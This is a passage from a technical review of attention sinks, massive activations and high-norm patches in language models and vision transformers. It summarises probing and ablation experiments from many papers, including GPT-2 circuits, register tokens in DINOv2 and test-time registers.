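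A further experiment separated the effect of a token attending to itself from the effect of its value vector remaining unmixed. In a text of one token repeated 64 times, a head can spread its attention widely and still output the original value vector, because all the value vectors are identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position in such a text developed massive activations. After one different token was inserted near the start, they appeared only up to about that point. The unmixed value therefore seems to trigger the massive activations. The result was consistent in three of the five models but depended on the choice of tokens in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

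Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a reason why a later layer can detect an unmixed vector. An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. If every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with some common direction, and is otherwise random, the expected squared length of a head's output is

$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2,$$

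where $p_i$ are the attention weights. With $\alpha=0.5$, a token that attends only to itself gets an output of length 1, while a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions gets one of about 0.57. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. The gap between the first two positions seems too small to produce such a sharp difference in their later vectors. Direction probably matters more, and Peng and colleagues find that the first position's vector already points in a fairly stable direction after one layer.

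Peng and colleagues also separate the effect of the first position from that of the BOS token. When they removed BOS from Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate over the whole network fell from 93.7% to 89.4%, but from the third layer onwards it stayed at about 95%. In this model, the learned BOS vector creates a sink in the earliest layers, and position alone is enough after that. In Mistral-7B, removing BOS cut the sink rate from 87.5% to 1.9%. They attribute the difference to training with a sliding window, which stops later tokens in a long text from attending to its start and so makes position zero an unreliable target.

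*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports similar results from swapping BOS with the token at position 16. In Llama-2-7B, both positions were strong sinks after the swap, with sink rates of 92% at the first position and 76% at the 16th. In Mistral-7B, most of the sink moved with BOS, and the rates were 17% and 64% respectively.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 reaches the same result by another route. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and it adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, begin by expanding the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ (leaving out the scaling):

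$$(x_iW_q+b_Q)\cdot(x_jW_k+b_K).$$

One of the resulting terms, $b_Q\cdot(x_jW_k)$, does not involve $i$, so it raises or lowers attention to token $j$ by the same amount for every token that attends to it. This term is exceptionally large for the first position. The first layer's feed-forward network gives the first position's vector three massive coordinates, and the key matrices of later layers map those coordinates close to the direction of $b_Q$.

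To test each part, they changed the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, over layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
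| After the first feed-forward network, swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| At the same point, swap the raw position vectors instead | 55.7% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, keeping its position vector | 56.1% |
| Skip every feed-forward network | 28.3% |
| Zero the key-matrix weights for the three massive coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

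The position signal, after the first feed-forward network processes it, controls where the sink forms. The token's identity again has almost no effect. The circuit doesn't fully explain the sink, because attention to the first position remains well above an even share without the query biases.

Sinks can form without any given part of this circuit. Llama models have them without a query bias, and Gu and colleagues found them in models with no position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues also cite sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks, and suggest that sinks meet a structural need, which training satisfies with whatever components are available. Their presence across these designs shows that training favours sinks, but this could be because sinks are useful and easy to learn, rather than because a network needs them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion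 from their training runs, in which they could suppress either sinks or massive activations without making the model predict worse.

### Why the first token cannot store the prompt

The first token cannot store information about the rest of the prompt because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. If the first token is always BOS, a developer could compute its keys and values once and store them with the model's weights. If it is an ordinary word, its vector could in principle carry the word's identity, but normalization suppresses most of that information after the spike.

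This leaves a no-op, a fixed bias and a limit on mixing as possible roles for the most prominent sink in language models. Attention to the sink can still be informative. The sink contributes $A_{is}v_s$ to token $i$, where the vector $v_s$ is fixed but the weight $A_{is}$ depends on token $i$ and its context. A head could add this vector to some tokens and not to others, and later layers could use it to tell those tokens apart. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports that a classifier can detect a model's false statements from how much attention the model's sinks receive. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors, which can't be pure no-ops.

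### Whether later sinks carry content

The mask allows a full stop in the middle of a text to attend to everything before it, so the token can store information. Only some models turn such tokens into sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) finds that idle heads in Llama-2-7B and OLMo, an open model, attend to both the start token and the first delimiter, while those in Llama-3.1-8B attend only to the start token when the input is prose. It suggests that training on more computer code, where delimiters carry meaning, makes models less likely to use them as sinks. Llama 3.1 trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens of code and Llama 2 on at most 0.16 trillion, but the three models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence for the explanation.

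According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, delimiters become sinks through much the same process as the first token. In early layers, their vectors are unusually large after normalization, so in several heads they attend mostly to themselves and their values stay largely unmixed with those of other tokens. The feed-forward network that amplifies the first token then produces a similar spike in the delimiters, and normalization makes their vectors nearly identical to that of the first token. Such a delimiter is a poor place to store content, because attention heads can access almost none of what it has gathered until the late layers cancel the spike.

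Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose a different use for later sinks, which they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, adds the same vector to each as a tag, and releases them into the residual stream, where the tag can be used to identify the group in later layers. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, each later token attended to one of two sinks. The head's outputs clustered by sink, and similar clusters were still visible 14 layers later.

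Their theoretical example shows how such a tag could be useful. The task is to average the numbers that follow a separator, as in 4, 8, [SEP], 1, 3, where the answer is 2. Each number is a vector $(x,-1)$ and the separator is $(0,-t)$. The dot product of a later number with the separator is $t$, so for large enough $t$ that number attends almost entirely to the separator in the first layer. The layer's value matrix turns the separator into $(0,t)$. With $t=50$, the second coordinates of 1 and 3 become about 49, while those of 4, 8 and the separator become about 0. A second layer can then attend equally to the tokens with high tags and average their first coordinates.

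The theorem shows that a model with these particular weights solves the task. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a proof that averaging requires the mechanism, but a model with other weights might solve the task differently. In the example, the separator's value vector is constant, so it stores nothing about the numbers. The information lies in which tokens receive that vector. The sink adds a fixed bias to selected tokens, which is neither storage nor a no-op.

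Their evidence that language models rely on such tags comes from compressing Phi-3 Medium. They removed half of its weights with each of three methods and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. The three models performed similarly without examples. As examples were added, the model compressed with OATS, which preserved the sinks, increasingly outperformed the other two, which had lost some of them. The mechanism could help a model tell the examples apart, but the three methods also change the weights in many other ways, any of which might affect learning from examples.

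Attempts to reconstruct the preceding text give more direct evidence that delimiters carry content. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to take a single token's vectors from all layers and reproduce the text before that token. This worked best for punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst for nouns. *Nugget* (2023), an earlier system that learns to represent a text by a tenth of its tokens, also selects mostly punctuation. The *Nugget* paper suggests that delimiters summarize the text before them, because predicting the end of a segment requires a model to process its meaning.

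Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 43.0% to 41.9% on a test of general knowledge and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test of reasoning over long texts. These drops are weak evidence that punctuation tokens store information, because deleting punctuation also makes the text harder to parse and unlike the training data. The reconstruction results are stronger evidence, but they concern delimiters in general, most of which may not be sinks. They also combine vectors from all layers, including layers before any spike.

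A token can become a sink partway through the network. *On the Existence and Behaviour of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks that form in the middle layers of several Qwen models and DeepSeek-14B, but not in Llama 3.1 or Phi-4. When DeepSeek-14B worked on mathematics problems, more than half of these sinks were spaces, and some appeared thousands of tokens into the text. Their vectors had ordinary lengths until layer 22, when a feed-forward network turned them almost exactly towards the BOS token's direction. Wong and colleagues identified these sinks partly by their similarity to BOS, so their search would have missed any that kept distinctive content. But the tokens they found could gather and pass on information for 21 layers before becoming nearly interchangeable with BOS.

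## What probes find inside high-norm patches of vision transformers

Unlike the first token of a language model, an image patch can attend to the whole input, so it could store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues looked for stored information in DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels.

Research on high-norm patches began with a drop in accuracy at finding objects in unlabelled photographs. On one benchmark, a method called LOST located an object correctly in 61.9% of the images when it used the original DINO, but in only 35.3% when it used a newer DINOv2 model. DINOv2's attention maps, unlike DINO's, had bright spots in empty background areas.

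### When and where high-norm patches appear

The spots coincided with high-norm patches. In DINOv2-g, the largest model in the family, most patch vectors have a norm (length) below 100, but a separate group has far larger norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of patches exceeded it.

In this 40-layer model, the high-norm vectors become distinct from the rest around layer 15. They appear only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) have them.

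High-norm patches tend to form where the image is redundant. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the network turned the pixels into vectors, before any attention. The patches that later became high-norm were unusually similar to their neighbours. They were also more common near the border, probably because people tend to centre the subject of a photograph. In the official DINOv2 model, their positions also formed vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to how training resized the position vectors. Smoothing that step removed the stripes but not the high-norm patches.

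### What a single patch reveals

Darcet and colleagues then ran their three linear probes, for position, pixels and image class, on the output vectors of single patches. For the image class probe, they used one random patch from each image. The table shows the results for DINOv2-g, including five of the 14 classification datasets.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
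| Position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Position, average distance from the right answer | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Aircraft models, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species, accuracy (%) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Places, accuracy (%) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

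Probes predict a patch's position and reconstruct its pixels less accurately when the patch has a high norm. The network adds position information to every patch before the first layer, so later layers must have overwritten it or made it harder to extract. The pixel result is surprising because high-norm patches are often blank, and a blank patch should be easier to reconstruct than a detailed one.

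High-norm patches hold more information about the whole image than ordinary patches do. Probes classify images more accurately from them on all 14 datasets, but the gap varies enormously. From a single high-norm patch, such as a patch of sky, a probe identifies the aircraft model 79.1% of the time, and this figure varies by only about half a point with the random choice of patch. On ImageNet, which covers 1,000 everyday categories, the advantage is 3.2 points, and high-norm patches remain 17 points behind [CLS]. Ordinary patches evidently hold a good deal of global information too, enough to distinguish everyday categories such as dogs and lorries but not aircraft models.

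### From presence to storage

Darcet and colleagues infer that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve global information". The probes support the claim about storage. Ordinary patches from the same network are a good control, and the difference in classification accuracy is too large to be an accident of the probe. But probes alone can't show that the model processes or retrieves this information. Their further evidence comes from retraining models with registers, which took over the high norms and much of the global information.

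Where the information comes from also matters. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) tracks the background patches in DINOv2-L that end up receiving more attention from [CLS] than any object patch does. These patches first attend heavily to [CLS], with a weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their norms rise sharply around layer 17, and [CLS] begins to concentrate its attention on them at about layer 18. When Ma and colleagues blocked attention from patches to [CLS] in every layer, the average norm of these patches fell from 523 to 124, while that of object patches fell only from 57 to 51.

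Some of the global information in high-norm patches may therefore duplicate what [CLS] already contains. Retrieving this duplicated information would add little to [CLS], but it might help other patches.

For object class, probes of trained registers, which take over from high-norm patches, also suggest that registers duplicate information in other tokens. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained ImageNet classifiers on the [CLS] vector and the average patch vector of three DINOv2 models. Adding the four registers to the classifiers' input changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. But registers improved predictions of an image's average colour in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026). Predictions from DINOv2's average patch vector had an $R^2$ of 0.735 (1 would be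 perfect), and adding the registers raised it to 0.820.

Even this doesn't show that the colour information was missing from the patches. When Drexlin and colleagues gave a separate probe all the patch vectors instead of their average, $R^2$ was only 0.573. The full set can't contain less information than its average, so the lower score must reflect how hard it is to fit a probe with so many inputs. Probe scores measure how easily a particular probe can extract information, not how much is there.

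### Nearly identical vectors

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, dispute that high-norm patches store anything about the image. In 500 ImageNet images, the high-norm patches of DINOv2-g had an average norm of 434, compared with 57.6 for the others. High-norm patches in the same image pointed in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them, compared with 72.8 degrees between patches in general. The direction also hardly changed from one image to the next, with a mean angle of 5.5 degrees between the averages of each image's high-norm patches.

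They could even predict the direction without looking at an image. They approximated each layer $i$ by a matrix $E_i$ and multiplied the matrices together:

$$G_i=E_iE_{i-1}\cdots E_0 .$$

Repeated multiplication tends to pull vectors towards the direction that the product stretches most, which is the leading left singular vector of $G_i$. From about layer 20 onwards, this direction was very close to that of the real high-norm patches. Wang and colleagues conclude that these patches contain essentially no information about the input, either local or global.

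High-norm patch vectors can be nearly parallel and still carry information about the image. Two vectors of length 434 at an angle of 5.5 degrees differ by a vector of length about 42, which is not much shorter than an ordinary patch vector. A high-norm patch can therefore consist of a large constant vector plus a smaller part that depends on the image, and a linear probe can subtract the constant. This would explain how a probe can identify aircraft from nearly parallel vectors.

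The smaller, image-specific part of a high-norm patch is harder for the network to use than for a probe. Normalization shrinks a patch of norm 434 about 7.5 times more than one of norm 57.6. Unless later matrices amplify the image-specific part, attention heads receive mostly the constant part, as they do from massive activations in language models. High-norm patches and massive activations also seem to have similar origins, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward networks.

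The value vectors suggest that heads receive little from some of these patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues inspected the last layer on five images. In DINOv2-L, certain patches had unusually long keys and short values, as one would expect if attending to them were a no-op. In the Base-sized OpenCLIP, the patches with the longest output vectors also had short values. Darcet and colleagues had noticed that OpenCLIP's high-norm patches stood out in maps of its keys and queries but not of its values, and suggested that the value matrix filters them out. These are visual impressions from a few images and only one layer, so heads in earlier layers might still retrieve something from these patches.

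### Which results recur in other models

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3, which learns from class labels. They added two hierarchical designs: Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, and PVT, which merges patches into progressively coarser grids. In each model, they counted the 2% of patches with the highest norms as outliers. Every model has outliers by this definition, even the small DINOv2-S, which has no separate high-norm group and therefore serves as a control.

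Each cell gives the result for ordinary patches, then for outliers.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S (control) | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
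| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

The global-information result replicates most clearly. Outliers beat ordinary patches by about ten points or more in DINOv2-g, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, but by only 1.4 points in the control. In DINOv2-g, outliers score almost exactly what Darcet and colleagues reported, but ordinary patches score 50.0% instead of 65.8%. The small ImageNet gap in the original experiment therefore seems to depend on how the probe is trained. Baxevanakis and colleagues used 200,000 images, each with at least one outlier.

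The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-g. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe predicts the exact position slightly more often from outliers than from ordinary patches, although its wrong predictions are further off for outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues count this as agreement with the original finding, but the difference in accuracy is in the opposite direction. In both OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, the probe recovers very little position information even from ordinary patches, so outliers could not show a large loss.

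Outliers are harder to reconstruct in all four plain vision transformers, including the control, DINOv2-S. The longest vectors in DINOv2-S don't fall on redundant patches, so those patches may be harder to reconstruct because they contain more detail. This explanation is less likely for DINOv2-g, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, where outliers fall on patches that resemble their neighbours.

The hierarchical models don't fit the original account. Probes reconstruct pixels better from Swin's outliers than from ordinary patches. From PVT's outliers, they classify worse but predict position perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial layout. A simpler explanation may be that the longest vector always appears in the same place. This would also produce a score of 100%, because PVT ends with a 7-by-7 grid, where 2% amounts to about one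 patch per image.

Model size predicts high-norm patches only within the DINOv2 family. Baxevanakis and colleagues found longer vectors in OpenCLIP-B than in the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach et al., 2025) also reports high-norm patches in small models. Bright spots in an attention map do not always indicate high norms either. In DINOv2-L, some patches receive a lot of attention from [CLS] but have output vectors of ordinary length.

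### DINO and the role of the training objective

The original DINO may be less of an exception among modern vision transformers than Darcet and colleagues say. They compared a Base-sized DINO, which has no high-norm patches, with DINOv2-g, but DINOv2 models of Base size and below have none either. DINO stands out only against OpenCLIP and DeiT3, which have high-norm patches even at Base size but differ from DINO in training data as well as objective.

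One hypothesis is that high-norm patches arise when training rewards only a summary of the whole image. Masked autoencoders don't have these patches, and Darcet and colleagues suggest the reason is that they learn by reconstructing hidden patches, with no image-level objective. OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and DeiT3, which learns from class labels, both have high-norm patches, which fits the hypothesis. SigLIP2, which also learns from images and text, fits it too. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the problem to be much worse in SigLIP2 than in DINOv2.

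The two DINO models fit this explanation less easily. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, which is a global objective. DINOv2 adds iBOT, which also trains the patches by having the model predict hidden ones, as *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) explains. The large versions of DINOv2 still have high-norm patches, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that these appeared again when its developers scaled up to seven billion parameters. If a patch-level objective were enough to prevent them, DINOv2 should have fewer than DINO at every size.

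Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of a more general tendency to represent an image's content in background patches. For each image, they found the patch most similar to [CLS] and checked whether it lay inside the box around the labelled object. It did in about 45% of images for DINO and 43% for a vision transformer trained on class labels. Convolutional networks trained in the same two ways scored 71% and 68%. DINO therefore shows the same tendency, but without high norms.

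This bias appears at the start of training, whereas high-norm patches take a third of DINOv2's training to form. Shi, Yu and Yang attribute the bias to the combination of image-level supervision and unrestricted attention. When they confined attention to small windows in every layer of a small model, the most [CLS]-like patch fell on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. Their account may explain why background patches contain global information, but not why some of those patches develop norms ten times larger than the rest.

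The cause of the high norms may vary with the training objective. Blocking attention from patches to [CLS] reduced the average norm of the affected patches in DINOv2-g from 478 to 53, close to the norm of ordinary patches. In OpenCLIP-L, Ma and colleagues found that the same change reduced the average only from 109 to 89, still more than three times the norm of ordinary patches.

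## Experiments that move or remove sink and register tokens in trained models

Probes can recover information about the whole image from high-norm patches, but they can't show whether the network uses it. Researchers test this by overwriting the vectors of sinks and registers while a trained network runs, and the results depend heavily on the replacement values.

### Zeros and averages in language models

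Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations of two Llama-2 models at the layer where these activations first appear, then let the later layers run as usual. They tried replacing each activation with zero and with its average over 100 other texts.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity | Accuracy on five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95 |
| | Zero | infinite | 36.75 |
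| | Average | 5.47 | 68.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| | Average | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Zeroing the same number of activations of median size did no harm.

The averages contain no information about the current text, so the model needs only a constant here, like the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y=Wx+b$.

The experiment doesn't show how the model uses the constant. It could shape the sink's value vector, so that heads add a fixed vector to other tokens, or it could shape the key, so that heads have somewhere to put unneeded attention. Zeroing the activations disrupts both, so a model that used its sink only to absorb unneeded attention could fail in the same way. Sun, Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, because in Llama-2-7B the sinks contributed nearly the same vector to every token in an example text.

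Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 17 models with massive activations. Replacing the activations with their averages hardly changed perplexity in any model, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Perplexity rose from 7.3 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon-7B, and only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. It changed by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B.

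Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail. One possible explanation is that later layers in some models restore the activation that the experiment removes. Zeroing does little damage in Falcon-2-11B, where the largest activation grows in several steps across the middle layers, so zeroing it at the first step leaves the later steps in place.

Suppressing the activations in every layer avoids this problem. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) clamped the three largest massive coordinates to zero or to the layer's median value throughout the network.

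| Model | Attention to BOS, before and after | Loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 / 0.550 | 3.8 / 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 / 0.713 | 3.4 / 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 / 0.049 | 3.2 / 14.1 |

Clamping random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. Zeroing at one layer barely affects GPT-2, but applying the clamp at every layer makes it fail badly. The sink is still present under the clamp, so the sink's disappearance can't explain the failure. Either GPT-2 and Pythia use the massive coordinates for something else, or the clamp damages these models by giving later layers inputs unlike any in training.

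In Llama-3-8B, the clamp removes the sink, but the clamped heads also seem to lose most of their ability to distinguish between tokens. They give BOS 0.049 of their attention and have an entropy of 3.84 nats, up from 1.37. In a 128-token text, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give BOS an average of 0.042 and have an average entropy of 3.88 nats. Li describes the effect as surgical because tokens still give about the same attention to themselves and to the previous token, but perfectly even attention would produce similar figures. Li tested only eight texts and notes that whole-network clamping is a stronger intervention than overwriting single activations.

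The GPT-2 result is hard to reconcile with that of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who weakened the same model's sink by removing the massive coordinates from its keys. Li's clamp also changes how layer normalization rescales the remaining coordinates, which may let those coordinates sustain the sink.

### Moving high-norm patches

In vision transformers, researchers can move the outliers as well as remove them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, describes how to do this by controlling a few neurons in the feed-forward networks. They call these register neurons and find them as follows:

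1. Run $M$ images through the model. In each image $i$, collect the set $O_i$ of patches whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for the Base-sized OpenCLIP).
2. For each neuron $n$ in each layer $\ell$ before the outliers form, average its activation $a_{\ell,n}$ over those patches and then over the images:

$$\bar a_{\ell,n}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{\ell,n}(i,p).$$

3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (ten in OpenCLIP).

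To move the outliers, they take each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copy it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then develops a high norm and attracts attention from [CLS], while the original outliers disappear. They could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons in the same way had no such effect, even with activations copied from register neurons. The method also works in DINOv2-L, with 45 neurons.

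Moving outliers directly tests whether a patch loses its local content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, often misclassifies an object when an attacker has written the name of another object on it. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the writing, which cut the success rate of these attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing cut it to 7.6%. The model therefore stops using what a patch shows once the patch becomes an outlier.

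### An extra token without training

Outliers can be moved to any patch, and Jiang and colleagues showed that they can also be moved outside the image. They added one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the register neurons' activations there. This "test-time register" absorbed the high norms and the attention without retraining.

They then trained linear probes to classify images from single tokens of DINOv2-L. The trained register comes from a separate model that had registers from the start.

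| Token | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6 |
| Central patch | 73.3 |
| High-norm patch | 84.5 |
| Trained register | 83.1 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 |

The extra token started with no information about the image but ended up with as much information about the image's class as a high-norm patch. Any token with these activations can therefore acquire global information as later layers process the image, without being trained to store it.

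The edited network also performs better on tasks that outliers had impaired. On one object-discovery benchmark, DINOv2-L located 32.2% of objects without registers, 53.8% with a test-time register and 56.2% with trained registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. OpenCLIP's object-discovery score rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, used test-time registers to guide a frozen image generator. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images fell from 20.5 to 20.1. They suggest that registers store smooth, scene-level properties such as lighting and layout. Their main evidence is a frequency analysis across the coordinates of the register's vector, which correlates moderately with smoothness in the image but doesn't measure it directly. The small improvement shows that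 another system can use information from registers, but not that the vision transformer itself uses it.

### Replacing the outliers with a constant

Removing the outliers altogether harms the model. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero in OpenCLIP without moving their activations elsewhere, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

In an appendix, they tested whether a constant could make up for the loss. They recorded the test-time register's key and value in every head, averaged each over 1,000 images, and gave the averages $k'$ and $v'$ to the head as an extra place to attend. With the register neurons still at zero, token $i$ then receives

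$$o_i=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}\,v'+\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j}{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}+\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}.$$

$k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every image, so they can't store anything about the current one. Accuracy returned to exactly 71.3%, and the high norms did not reappear. For this task, OpenCLIP therefore needs its outliers only for the constant key and value they provide. Repeating the test with $v'=0$ would show whether the value matters or the heads only need a key to attend to.

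Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a single token could replace several trained registers. They combined the four registers of DINOv2-L into one synthetic token, taking for each coordinate whichever of the four values was furthest from zero. The vector this token contributed to other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the original contribution of all four. They conclude that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations, but the match is fairly loose. Even after the best rescaling, the difference between the two vectors would be about 55% as long as the original. The synthetic token also takes its values from the current image's registers, so the test can't show whether image-specific content matters.

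### Does the content of a trained register matter?

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing all four of DINOv2's registers in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. In the largest model, only one of the four registers had massive activations.

In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested the small versions of DINOv2 with registers and of DINOv3, both of which have four registers. After every layer, they replaced the registers with zeros, with averages over 5,000 images, with random noise of the same mean and variance, or with registers from other images.

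| Replacement | DINOv2: classification (%) | DINOv2: segmentation (%) | DINOv3: classification (%) | DINOv3: segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Averages | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Replacing the registers does harm only when the replacement is zeros. Zeroing four random patches instead lowered classification accuracy by at most one point, so the damage is specific to the registers. Replacing [CLS] with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level, so the experiment can detect a token whose content matters. Registers from other images contain realistic information about the wrong image, yet substituting them doesn't lower the scores.

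The averages changed the patch vectors slightly. In DINOv2, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the originals, compared with 0.605 after zeroing. Some image-specific information may therefore reach the patches without affecting these tasks. Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to tests on frozen features and leave open whether registers matter more after further training.

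Their results also suggest that registers take over part of [CLS]'s role. Zeroing [CLS] lowered segmentation performance by 37.1 points in the small DINOv2 without registers but by less than one point in the version with registers. One explanation is that patches need some token to provide a constant, and [CLS] does so when there are no registers. This result also comes from zeroing, so it may overstate how much the patches depend on [CLS].

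### A sparse-autoencoder study that points the other way

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report that the content of registers matters a great deal. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the registers and another on the high-norm patches at layer 8 of small DINOv2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A vision-language model then described the image patches that activated each feature most. Register features seemed to represent objects and other high-level concepts, while high-norm patch features seemed to represent texture and background.

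One experiment measured importance by removing a token's five most active features, putting the altered vector back and comparing the network's later representations with the originals.

| Autoencoder | Drop in similarity without the five most active features (%) | Drop without the five least active features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| High-norm patches | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |
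| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Removing the least active register features does almost as much damage as removing the most active ones. The damage therefore can't depend much on which concepts those features represent, even though register features at first appear about 150 times more important than the features of high-norm patches. Varma and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that the registers stabilize the network.

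Poor reconstruction could explain the result, since the register autoencoder's vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. If the altered registers differ this much from real ones regardless of which features are missing, both versions of the test would disrupt the network in much the same way. Parodi and colleagues saw a similar amount of damage when they zeroed the same model's registers.

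Varma and colleagues also replaced registers with averages, one register at a time. Replacing one lowered similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. They infer that the model can lose one register but not two. Their result conflicts with Parodi and colleagues' finding that patch vectors keep a similarity of 0.959 when averages replace all four registers. The two teams may have computed the averages differently. An average over several registers, for example, could be unlike any register that the network normally produces.

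The comparison with high-norm patches is weaker still. Darcet and colleagues found no separate high-norm group in DINOv2 models this small, so the patches Varma and colleagues selected, the 2.37% with the longest vectors, are probably ordinary. The network can lose a few ordinary patches with little effect, as Parodi and colleagues' random-patch test shows. The 0.31% figure is therefore weak evidence about the high-norm patches of larger models.

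### Image tokens that become sinks in language models

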